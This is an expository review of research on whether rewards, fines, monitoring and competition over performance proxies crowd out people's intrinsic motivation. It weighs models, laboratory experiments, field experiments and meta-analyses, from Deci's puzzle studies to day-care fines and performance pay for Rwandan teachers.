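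Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also distinguish categorical harm, which comes from the mere presence of an incentive, from marginal harm, which grows with the incentive's size. One of their anecdotes helps explain the difference. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year, beyond which it would dock pay. The number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold compared with the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and in the following year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

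The new limit made no financial difference to a firefighter who normally took three sick days a year. If firefighters like him began calling in sick more often, they must have been reacting to the rule itself, since the penalty never applied to them. But the totals don't show who took the extra days, and the cancelled bonuses gave everyone a separate grievance. Some firefighters may also have come to see 15 days as an allowance to use up.

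The presence of a reward and its size can have opposite implications for policy. The next table uses the earlier algebra, again with θ₀ = 1. In one column, any reward lowers motivation by 0.3, regardless of its size. In the other, motivation falls by 0.8 per unit of reward.

| Reward (*b*) | Goal value if presence does the harm | Goal value if size does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
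| 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.40 |

If the mere presence of a reward reduces motivation, a small reward is the worst choice, and the regulator should pay either nothing or more than 0.6, where the extra measured work makes up for the lost motivation. If the size of the reward reduces motivation, every increase makes the outcome worse, and a regulator who has to pay something should pay as little as possible. An experiment that tests only one level of reward cannot distinguish these two cases.

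Crowding out can call for a larger reward rather than a smaller one. Suppose a regulator needs a goal value of 2.5. Without crowding out, a reward of 0.5 achieves it. If motivation falls by 0.3 per unit of reward, the regulator needs a reward of 1.25, because each unit is less effective but still raises the goal value.

### Competition among many agents

In the models so far, each agent faces the regulator alone. But scientists, and to some extent schools and hospitals, also compete with one another, and those who score badly may lose their place. To study this competition, Braganza (2022) simulated a population of agents, typically 100, competing over many rounds in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*.

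Each agent has a way of working, which Braganza calls a practice. He represents the proxy and the goal as two directions, and the proxy's quality as the angle between them. At 0° they coincide and the proxy is perfect. At 45°, his main case, a unit of effort aimed wholly at the proxy adds 1 to the proxy and about 0.7 to the goal, while a unit aimed wholly at the goal does the reverse. At 90°, effort aimed wholly at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. Agents' practices start at random points between the two directions.

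In each round, the agents look at everyone's scores and adjust their effort. An agent gains satisfaction from her contribution to the goal, weighted by how much she cares about it (*g*). She also wants her score to exceed a survival threshold, which depends on the strength of competition. At a strength of 0.9, only the top 10% exceed it. Falling short of the threshold hurts 2.25 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount pleases. This figure comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Effort reduces her satisfaction, but less so if she is talented.

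After the agents choose their effort, some of those below the threshold lose their place. In the main runs, each faces a risk of about 10% per round. A newcomer fills the vacancy and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change, but doesn't inherit the winner's talent. Practices that produce high scores therefore spread through the population, even though no agent decides to become more cynical.

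Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with *g* set to zero, so that the agents cared only about winning. Stronger competition made them work harder and kept talented agents in the system, but it also removed agents whose practices favoured the goal. With a 45° proxy, performance on both the proxy and the goal peaked at a competition strength of about 0.6. Beyond that, more and more agents saw no hope of winning and reduced their effort. The most goal-oriented agents were the most motivated when competition was mild, but among the least motivated when it was intense, even if they were talented. Some of them lost despite contributing more to the goal than many winners.

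With a 90° proxy, an official who looked only at scores would still have set the strength of competition at about 0.6, although much weaker competition would have served the goal best.

Braganza used longer runs of 10,000 rounds to test whether caring about the goal could stop the drift towards the proxy. In an earlier model of science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, researchers did not care about the goal, and their practices drifted to the worst available. With *g* set to 1 in Braganza's model, the drift stopped before that point. Agents whose practices moved even closer to the proxy contributed less to the goal, got less satisfaction from their work, and so put in too little effort to survive.

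The stopping point depended mainly on the quality of the proxy and on *g*. Competition affected how fast the population got there, and the best level of competition fell to about 0.2. Braganza calls the result lock-in, because every agent values the goal and knows that the system serves it poorly, yet competition keeps the system as it is. When he let agents choose their own practices instead of inheriting them, they settled roughly twice as far from pure pursuit of the proxy. This somewhat supports the case for professional discretion, provided the professionals care about the goal.

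The model doesn't include crowding out. Braganza fixes *g* for each run, so competition can't make an agent care less about the goal. The discouraged agents he reports stop trying because the threshold is out of reach, but they value the goal as much as ever and will try again if the threshold comes down. Agents also get less from their work as practices drift toward the proxy, even though they care about the goal as much as before. With a 45° proxy, an agent whose work has come to aim wholly at the proxy gets about 0.7*g* from each unit of effort, while one who aims wholly at the goal gets *g*.

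Demotivation would therefore have to be added to the model, most simply by making *g* fall as competition rises. Competition would then probably affect where the drift stops as well as how fast it gets there, and the best level of competition might be lower than Braganza found. This is a conjecture from the model's structure, and only new simulations could confirm it.

Braganza derives three remedies from his results: improve the proxy, reduce competition, or strengthen intrinsic motivation. He considers a better proxy the most robust remedy, though a perfect one is often impossible, for instance when the goal concerns events that haven't happened yet. Weaker competition slows the drift and makes the agents happier. Intrinsic motivation depends on how much people value the goal and how well they understand their own effect on it, so he suggests education and awareness campaigns. In the model,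 a regulator can apply each remedy without affecting the other two, but this no longer holds if proxies demotivate people. Reducing competition might then also raise *g*, while a hospital that improved its proxy by watching its staff more closely might lower *g* and lose part of the benefit.

In Braganza's model, agents discover new practices by chance. The preprint *Understanding Proxy Failure* reports seven simulated experiments on how agents that learn by trial and error find shortcuts, and how those shortcuts spread. Agents were more likely to discover shortcuts if they began with less knowledge, explored more, or planned further ahead. The finding about knowledge fits poorly with Moldoveanu's view that expertise is what lets agents outwit a regulator, although the finding about planning fits it well.

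Shortcuts spread more readily in dense networks and in networks divided into distinct groups. They spread faster and lasted longer when the agents who found them early had many connections. Agents who tended to copy the most common behaviour around them often abandoned shortcuts if they had many neighbours. In a university, it would matter whether a well-connected professor or an isolated postdoc first learns to split one study into three papers. Two departments with equally devoted staff and the same targets could differ greatly in how much gaming occurs, so the amount of gaming is a poor guide to how much people care.

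### Working out the size of the loss

Models can show that a claim is consistent and what conditions it needs, but not how large *c* is. With θ₀ = 1 and a reward of 0.5, the goal value falls to 1.7 if *c* is 0.8 but rises to 2.42 if *c* is 0.08, and both values of *c* are equally consistent with the algebra. *c* is also unlikely to be a single number. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, it would depend on how much the worker already knows, and it would be negative for someone who took the reward as a compliment.

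The fall in unmeasured effort can be used to estimate *c* only if the tasks don't compete. In that case, if a reward of 0.5 reduces unmeasured effort from 1 to 0.6, *c* is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Now suppose the tasks do compete, with an extra cost of *kmu* when the agent does both. If *k* is 0.5, the same reward halves unmeasured effort, from 0.67 to 0.33, even with no crowding out. Total effort is a better guide. It equals (*b* + 2θ)/(1 + *k*), so in this model the reward lowers it only if *c* is above 1/2, whatever the value of *k*. In the example without crowding out, total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67.

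Experimenters often avoid the problem by giving people a single task and rewarding it. In the algebra, effort on a rewarded task falls only if *c* is above 1, which is a demanding test. The reward could increase effort in the experiment even if *c* were 0.8, at which the goal would suffer in a job with unmeasured work. Removing the reward can reveal more if the damage persists, as Bénabou and Tirole expect, because effort then falls below its starting point. If motivation recovers as soon as the payments stop, effort returns to its starting point and experimenters miss the harm the reward did while it lasted.

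## Laboratory experiments on reward and control

Since about 1970, psychologists have been testing whether rewards lower motivation, usually with the same basic design. They choose a task that people enjoy without pay and reward some of the participants for doing it. Then they stop the reward, leave each person alone with the task and something else to do, and record how long the person keeps doing the task. They use this free-choice time to measure intrinsic motivation, because nobody has asked the person to continue or offered a reward for it.

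The first results surprised people because behaviourism dominated psychology at the time. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) recount in *Beyond Reinforcement* that behaviourists held that rewards and punishments make an action more or less probable. On that view, people should do more of an activity while they are rewarded for it and return towards their old level when the rewards stop, so a fall below that level needed another explanation.

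### Puzzles, headlines and felt-tip pens

Deci (1971), in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, described three experiments. In the first, 24 undergraduates fitted puzzle blocks into set shapes in sessions on three days. Half of them earned $1 for each shape they completed in the second session, and the others were never paid. During every session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzle instead of doing something else, such as reading a magazine.

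| Average seconds on the puzzle, out of 480 | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students paid in session 2 | 248.2 | 313.9 | 198.5 |
| Students never paid | 213.9 | 205.7 | 241.8 |

The paid students spent 49.7 seconds less on the puzzle in the third session than in the first, and the unpaid students spent 27.9 seconds more. Deci's result is the difference between these two changes, 77.6 seconds. Over a third of it comes from the unpaid students' increase, so payment may have kept some students from becoming more interested in the puzzle as well as making others less interested.

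With 12 people in each group, a few bored students could produce a gap of this size. Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* gives the figure as 77.6 seconds and calls the drop significant, but the result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Deci wrote only that motivation "tended to decrease" when he used money as a reward.

In another experiment, which was closer to a job, eight students wrote headlines for a college newspaper, and Deci paid some of them 50 cents a headline for part of the term. After the payments stopped, those writers worked more slowly than the unpaid ones. However, speed is a doubtful measure of interest, since someone who enjoys writing headlines may take longer over them. The remaining experiment used the puzzle again, with another 24 students, but offered praise instead of payment. Praise tended to raise motivation relative to the control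 group, so the type of reward seemed to matter even in these early experiments.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known follow-up, *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, in 1973. They watched children at a nursery school and picked 51 who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They told 18 of the children beforehand that drawing would earn them a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Another 18 received the same certificate as a surprise, and 15 received nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom again, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded who used them.

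The children who had expected the certificate spent 8.59% of their free time drawing, about half as much as the children who got nothing (16.73%). Those who got it as a surprise spent 18.09%. The surprise group makes this experiment more informative than Deci's, because these children received the same prize for the same drawing without losing interest. The other children therefore lost interest because they drew in order to get the prize, not because they received it.

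The researchers also asked judges to rate the pictures from the reward session on a scale from 1 to 5. Pictures by the children who expected a certificate averaged 2.18, against 2.69 for those who got nothing. The lower quality could reflect lost interest, but it could also be the ordinary diversion of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because a child who wants a certificate has a good reason to hurry, however she feels about drawing. The later fall in free-choice time is hard to explain that way, because by then there was no certificate to hurry for.

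### Control and information

Lepper and his colleagues called their explanation overjustification. People partly work out their own motives by looking at what they do and why. A child who draws for a certificate has an obvious reason for drawing, so she concludes that she draws for the certificate and sees no reason to draw without one. She uses the reward to draw a conclusion about herself, perhaps wrongly, whereas the worker in Bénabou and Tirole's signalling model uses it to learn about the task from someone better informed.

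Deci and Richard Ryan proposed a different account, cognitive evaluation theory, which became part of their broader self-determination theory. They think people need to feel that they act by choice and that they are good at what they do. A reward can affect both feelings. Its controlling aspect is the pressure it puts on someone to behave in a certain way, and its informational aspect is the feedback it gives her about her competence. Her intrinsic motivation falls if she experiences the reward mainly as pressure and rises if she experiences it mainly as a sign of her ability. Praise should help because it is not usually agreed in advance and gives a lot of information about competence, whereas a fee for simply taking part applies pressure without giving any such information.

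Rewards for doing well are the difficult case because they are both strongly informative about competence and strongly controlling. By the early 1980s, some experimenters had found that such rewards raised motivation compared with rewards for just doing the task, and others had found that they lowered it. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983), in *Relation of Reward Contingency and Interpersonal Context to Intrinsic Motivation*, reviewed these results and then gave puzzles to 96 college students under various reward conditions. They concluded that the effect depends on whether the information or the control is more prominent, and that the manner of giving the reward matters. A head teacher might hand over a bonus with the words "your class did very well" or "your class did as well as it should have". The money is the same, but the second remark makes the bonus a judgement of whether the teacher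 has complied.

The reasoning is circular if researchers call a reward controlling because motivation fell and informational because it rose, since no result could then count against the theory. They can avoid this only by deciding in advance which version of the reward is controlling, for example by scripting what the experimenter says.

The theory doesn't predict a single effect for all performance measures. A clinician can learn from a hospital's statistics how her results compare with other people's, but she also comes under pressure to improve the numbers. The infection rates in Muller's favourite project probably felt more like information because no penalty came with them. The theory also suggests that a measure is most likely to demotivate people who do badly on it, since they get bad news as well as pressure.

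Most of these experiments test rewards, but a proxy can involve watching someone without paying her. In 1975 Lepper and Greene gave nursery-school children puzzles and told some of them that an adult would be watching through a camera. The watched children later showed less interest in the puzzles, as did children who expected a reward. Being watched is closer than being rewarded to the situation of the nurse whose hospital logs her work minute by minute. But nobody used the camera to score or compare the children, and nothing about their future depended on what it recorded.

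### The dispute between the meta-analyses

Small experiments such as Deci's can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about 100 people in each group. Researchers usually address this problem with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, but two teams that combined much the same experiments came to opposite conclusions.

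In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 published experiments. They found that praise raised intrinsic motivation and that rewards overall did not lower it. The main exception was a tangible reward that people expected and received merely for doing the task. They therefore saw little reason for schools to worry about using rewards.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) responded with an analysis of 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. They included unpublished dissertations, which helps because journals tend to favour striking results. They concentrated on tasks that people already found interesting, and separated rewards by what people had to do to get them. The table shows the difference in intrinsic motivation between rewarded and unrewarded people, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means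 that the rewarded people had less intrinsic motivation.

| Reward | Example | Free-choice time | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Telling someone she did well | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Payment for taking part | A certificate for drawing | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Payment for finishing | $1 for each completed shape | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Payment for doing well | A prize for beating most other students | −0.28 | No significant effect |

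If free-choice time follows a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group, which is a moderate loss. Rewards had smaller effects on the interest people reported, and payment based on performance had no clear effect on it. Somebody who stops doing puzzles but still says she likes them may have lost less motivation than her behaviour suggests, or she may not have noticed the change.

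The teams disagreed largely because they grouped the studies differently. If a reviewer averages praise at +0.33 with payment for taking part at −0.40, the result is about −0.04, and rewards in general look harmless. But a school has to choose particular rewards, and the average doesn't show what effect each one has. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, argued that the 1994 analysis had serious flaws and reached the wrong conclusion. They objected, among other things, that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. A reward can't reduce people's interest in a task if they had none to begin with, so including dull tasks pulls the average towards zero.

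Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, replied the same year with an analysis of 145 studies that this time separated dull tasks from interesting ones. On dull tasks, rewards increased free-choice time. On interesting tasks, praise raised motivation, but expected tangible rewards lowered it if they were only loosely tied to performance. When rewards depended closely on performance, motivation rose or stayed the same.

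By then both sides accepted that praise tends to raise motivation, that surprise rewards do little harm, that rewards do not undermine interest in dull tasks, and that paying people in advance just for doing something they enjoy can reduce their later interest in it. They still disagreed about rewards for performance, the type that most proxies at work involve. To explain why such rewards might help, Cameron's side drew on the psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, which holds that people whose effort is regularly rewarded come to find effort itself less unpleasant. In an experiment published in 2005, Cameron, Pierce and colleagues rewarded undergraduates for achievement while they were learning a problem-solving task or taking a test on it, and found that both types of reward increased later interest.

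In many of the performance-reward experiments in the 1999 analysis, everybody did well enough to receive the full reward, which seldom happens in a workplace. In the experiments where people received less than the maximum, the effect on free-choice time was −0.88, the largest in the whole analysis. An effect of that size would put the average participant at about the 19th percentile of the unrewarded group. This condition looks more realistic, and so more relevant to proxies than the overall averages, because a league table places most schools below the top. But people who receive a smaller reward also learn that they did badly, which can discourage them even if no money is involved. To isolate the harm done by the reward, researchers would have to compare them with people who got equally bad news and no payment. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since a ranking involves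 both the reward and the bad news.

In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement* (2017), Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky tracked what people did from moment to moment after a temporary reward ended. Engagement dropped at once but then returned to its earlier level or rose above it. They attributed the drop to people wanting a break after working hard, rather than to any loss of intrinsic motivation. Experimenters who measure free choice for a few minutes right after the last payment could easily mistake a rest for lost interest. But this explanation doesn't fit the two classic experiments, because Deci's third session took place on a different day from the paid one, and the nursery-school children had at least a week to rest after drawing for six minutes.

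Research since then has settled less than its volume might suggest. *We Know This Much Is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan and colleagues, 2022) reviews existing meta-analyses on self-determination theory. Such a review can show whether earlier summaries agree, but any bias in the small experiments behind them carries over. A large replication across many laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance, would be better evidence than another summary. On the existing evidence, it is reasonable to believe that expected tangible rewards can reduce interest in an enjoyable task, but much less certain that well-designed rewards for performance do so.

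### The price of imposing a minimum

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested distrust more directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their game, one player, the agent, starts with 120 points, and the other, the regulator, starts with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, and the regulator receives double that number. A purely selfish agent would give nothing. If the agent gives 40, both players end up with 80.

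Before the agent's choice takes effect, the regulator can leave her free to give any amount or can impose a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum at 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. It protects the regulator from selfish agents and costs nothing to impose, so standard economic theory recommends always using it. Falk and Kosfeld asked each agent what she would give in either case, and the averages were:

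| Minimum available to the regulator | Average given if the regulator imposed it | Average given if the regulator did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The lowest minimum reduced the amount given the most, by about half. This resembles the earlier case in which the mere presence of an incentive does the harm, so a small incentive is the worst choice. Minimums of 5 and 20 both convey distrust, but a minimum of 5 secures very little, while a minimum of 20 forces everyone to give nearly as much as agents give on average when no minimum is set.

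Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules of the game, rather than the regulator, fixed the minimum at 10. Agents gave more than they did when a regulator had chosen to impose the same minimum. The constraint was identical, so they were apparently reacting to the choice and what it implied about them. This is good support for one part of the trust argument, that people notice and respond to an implied accusation.

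The experiment gives less support to the idea that insulted people become indifferent. In the game, the person who shows distrust also loses when the agent gives less, so an offended agent can punish the person responsible. In a hospital, the ministry imposes the target but the patients bear the loss. To test whether an offended agent would also give less to someone blameless, the game would need a third player who receives the points but has no part in the decision to impose a minimum.

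The agents were also not doing any work. They were students giving away part of the 120 points they had just received, to a stranger they would not deal with again. The 'drop was in their generosity, which is related to a professional's wish to do good but much easier to withdraw. A surgeon may resist ceasing to care because she would lose something she spent years acquiring, and the students had no comparable reason to stay generous.

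Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 and found weaker effects. They ran the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants from different student populations. They largely confirmed that agents hold back when a regulator controls them, but the reduction was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the regulator. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this one repetition and classes its outcome as mixed.

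Both findings can be true because control affects generous and selfish agents in opposite ways. Suppose seven of ten agents would freely give 25 points each and the other three would give nothing, for an average of 17.5. A minimum of 5 raises the three selfish agents' gifts to 5. If the generous agents take offence and cut their gifts to 20, the average falls to 15.5 and the minimum leaves the regulator worse off. If they cut them only to 24, the average rises to 18.3. A regulator who looks only at the total will then see an improvement, even though the generous agents have lost some goodwill. As with the devoted and indifferent clinicians, the result depends on how many people of each type there are and how strongly the devoted ones react.

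One-off games between strangers leave out the history that people share at work. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, added some of this history by introducing control into an existing relationship with workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### A coin flip with mixed instructions

The coin-flip experiment that Fernández-Dols cited in his commentary began as a reply to the psychologist Daniel Batson. Batson's team had asked participants to divide two tasks between themselves and another person, one offering a chance of a prize and the other dull. Participants could decide by flipping a coin in private, which the team told them was fair. Those who flipped the coin still gave themselves the better task far more often than chance would predict. Batson's team called this hypocrisy, because participants generally agreed that taking the better task was not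 the most moral thing to do.

Fernandez Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010), in *Hypocrites or maligned cooperative participants?*, attributed the hypocrisy to the instructions instead. They argued that the experimenter had made two contradictory demands, inviting participants to pursue their own interest in private and then expecting them to profess a more generous standard in public. When the researchers removed either demand, the hypocrisy disappeared.

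The summary in Fernández-Dols's commentary on the article by John and colleagues credited fair procedure as well as clear instructions. The 2010 abstract supports the part about clarity but doesn't mention procedural fairness. For a regulator, removing a contradiction may only mean getting a hospital to stop telling its staff to treat the sickest patients first while rewarding them for the number they treat. Making the procedure fair might mean giving staff a say in the target or a way to appeal against it, and this experiment gives little reason to expect either to reduce gaming.

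It is also unclear how much honesty the clearer instructions produced. Batson's team inferred hypocrisy from the gap between what people did in private and how they judged it afterwards. That gap can close because people behave better, or because they no longer feel obliged to say they should have behaved better. If the experimenter openly allows participants to take the better task, they can take it every time without being hypocrites.

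## Field experiments and pooled studies of people at work

Laboratory results on rewards may not carry over to workplaces. A student who loses interest in a puzzle can put it down, but an employee who loses interest in her job still has to turn up because she needs the pay. Some researchers have therefore run experiments inside real organisations, the best known of which was about customers.

### A fine for late parents

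Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than 10 minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, added to their monthly bill. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The averages below come from the researchers' figures for each centre.

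| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Ordinary price theory can't explain the increase. Ten shekels was cheap when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour, but lateness had previously been free, so the theory predicts that the fine would reduce it.

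One explanation is in the title, "A Fine Is a Price." On this account, parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. The fine turned her kindness into a service they could buy as often as it suited them, which crowded out a moral reason for coming on time. But this fits the last four weeks badly, because the fine had been removed by then and lateness should have begun to seem like an imposition again. To explain those weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

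Their other main explanation involves no loss of goodwill. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent could fear that the centre would expel her child if she was late too often. Once the fine appeared, she could infer that the owner was mild and would do nothing worse than charge 10 shekels. Parents tested this over three or four weeks and came late more often. Dropping the fine gave them no new reason to worry, so they kept coming late. This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's argument that people read incentives as information, except that the parents learned about the owner instead of the task. This explanation is simpler because a single assumption accounts for both the rise in lateness and its persistence after the fine ended, but Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not rule out either explanation. The study that people most often cite for crowding out may therefore not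 be an example of it.

Some readers doubt the data as well. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an email from Nick Brown, who found it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. For instance, the number of children at each centre appears to stay the same for 20 weeks, though a commenter replied that the paper simply gives one enrolment figure per centre. Brown added that when the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked to speak to the centres' staff, the authors promised to put him in touch but then lost the list of names. None of this shows that anything was wrong.

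*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short unpublished draft, describes a repeat of the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose at the six centres with the fine, and it rose further when the fine ended. This time the researchers had records for each family, and the families that had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. If the fine had worked mainly by weakening a sense of duty, one might have expected the largest change among parents who had been careful to arrive on time. But parents with awkward working hours benefit most from being able to pay a small fine for lateness, whatever their sense of duty, so the pattern is only a hint that the fine worked mainly in some other way.

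A fine had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where 32 after-school centres began fining late parents in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of 40%. The town had consulted parents through a working group and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child.

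Both explanations of the Haifa result fit this. The consultation and the appeal to the staff's interests may have protected the parents' sense of duty. The threat of exclusion also meant that parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen. The town changed all these things at once and fined parents at every centre, so no comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. Lateness before the fine also differed, at about 5% of pick-ups in Haifa and 0.6% in Asnières. Almost every parent in Asnières was already arriving on time without a fine, so the fine could have destroyed plenty of goodwill, yet lateness fell.

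Collecting children on time was not paid work for these parents, so they had no years of training behind it and nobody judged their competence by it. The centres wanted parents to be on time and measured exactly that, which left no gap between proxy and goal. The fine is useful evidence that a penalty can backfire and have a lasting effect, but a teacher or doctor has more reasons to keep doing the job well.

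### Procurement officers in Punjab

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, compared trust with reward in a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The government's procurement officers buy supplies for public offices, and monitors approve the purchases. Among 600 officers in 26 districts, they shifted authority from the monitors to the officers and introduced financial incentives for performance. Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9% without lowering quality, while performance pay had little effect overall.

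Officials responded to being trusted and hardly at all to a bonus, which seems to fit the trust argument. But the gain from autonomy was larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year. An officer who finds a cheap supplier in the autumn gets little benefit if approval comes the following summer, and autonomy removed that obstacle. If officers had simply worked harder because they felt trusted, those with prompt monitors should have improved by about as much.

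Bandiera and colleagues found that autonomy led the officers to spend more time on procurement, and that this lowered prices only where monitors caused delays. The extra hours could reflect pride in a job that was now properly theirs, or a sensible judgement that looking for bargains had become worth the trouble.

Performance pay worked where monitors approved purchases promptly, so its weak average effect combines officers who could respond to the bonus with officers who couldn't. In other studies too, a weak average effect could mean either that workers were unable to respond to a bonus or that the bonus added one motive and destroyed another. The first explanation is more likely here, because there is no obvious reason why crowding out would depend on how quickly a monitor approves a purchase.

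In *Autonomy*, a VoxDev article about the experiment, the researchers wrote that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. They recommended rigorous audits afterwards, so the officers' work would still be subject to an outside check. They also warned that giving officers more authority might attract dishonest applicants in the long run, though it might also improve supervision.

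### Teachers who applied for one contract and got another

A performance contract can change both how hard current employees work and who applies for the job. If a school introduces bonuses and its results improve, an observer can't tell whether the bonuses motivated the teachers or attracted better ones. Bonuses may also repel devoted applicants while making everyone else work harder, so that one effect hides the other.

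Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, separated the two effects in Rwandan primary schools by drawing lots twice. They first assigned whole teacher labour markets at random to one of two contracts. Some offered applicants a fixed wage. Others offered "pay-for-percentile", a scheme that rewards a teacher according to how her pupils rank against pupils who started at a similar level. After the recruits had taken up their posts, the researchers drew lots again, this time school by school, and the recruits had not expected it. Some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage now worked under performance pay, and some who had applied for performance pay now received a fixed wage. That produced four groups:

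| | School uses performance pay | School pays a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for performance pay | Group A | Group B |
| Applied for a fixed wage | Group C | Group D |

Groups C and D answered the same kind of advertisement, so they should contain similar people, and any difference between their pupils comes from how the teachers responded to the contract. Groups A and C worked under the same contract but answered different advertisements, so a difference between them reflects who applied. Comparing A with D combines the two effects, which is what a government would see if it switched from fixed wages to performance pay and kept the new system.

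By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through effort alone. The total effect, including the change in who applied, was 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.16 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

This counts against any general claim that performance measures make people do their work worse. The teachers in Group C had applied for an ordinary salary and were then given a contract that tied their pay to results. If such a contract insults professionals, they had good reason to feel insulted, but performance pay still raised effort. They were also new to their posts, so on Bénabou and Tirole's account demotivation should have been especially visible here. There is also no sign that the contract put off good teachers. If anything, the difference between 0.20 and 0.16 suggests that it attracted slightly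 better applicants, though the gap is too small to rely on.

The result does not rule out a moderate loss of motivation because, as in the earlier model, rewarded work can improve while the rest of the job suffers. The Rwandan contract paid for something close to pupils' learning. A teacher could have raised learning while spending less time comforting unhappy children or helping colleagues plan lessons, and test scores would not show the change. But learning is a large part of what a ministry of education wants, so the experiment puts a limit on how much the contract could have damaged the goal.

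### What motivation adds to quality and quantity

Individual experiments cover one job in one country, so pooled studies are useful too. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples, totalling 212,468 people, from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. It examined how well interest in a task predicts performance and whether incentives change that relationship, whereas earlier meta-analyses had mostly examined whether rewards reduce interest.

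Across all the samples, the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.26, after correction for imprecise measurement. In workplaces it was 0.34, which means that differences in motivation account for about 12% of the differences in performance. That share is modest but too large for a regulator to ignore.

The difference between quality and quantity matters more for proxies. Cerasoli and colleagues classed performance as quantity when researchers counted units of output, such as problems solved, and as quality when they judged the work by some other standard, such as creativity. They then combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to see how well each factor predicts performance when the other stays constant. A weight of 0.35 means that people one standard deviation higher on that factor perform 0.35 standard deviations better.

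| Type of performance | Weight of intrinsic motivation | Weight of incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| All types together | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Incentives are associated with more output but barely with higher quality. Most proxies are counts, and quality is often the part of a job they miss. As a rough calculation, suppose, generously, that these weights describe cause and effect, and that a new bonus strengthens incentives by one standard deviation while lowering intrinsic motivation by half of one. Quantity rises by 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.21. Quality changes by 0.06 − 0.175, a fall of about 0.12. Quality falls once motivation drops by more than 0.17 standard deviations, but quantity doesn't fall until the drop reaches about 1.4. A drop between those two values produces the awkward case from the earlier model, in which the regulator sees the proxy improve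 while the goal gets worse.

The assumption about cause is a big one, because only five of the studies manipulated people's motivation, too few to analyse separately. In the rest, motivation may have improved performance, or people may have enjoyed the work because they were good at it. The correlation was 0.37 when people rated their own performance and 0.26 when somebody or something else measured it, so part of the link probably comes from people who like their work and think well of themselves.

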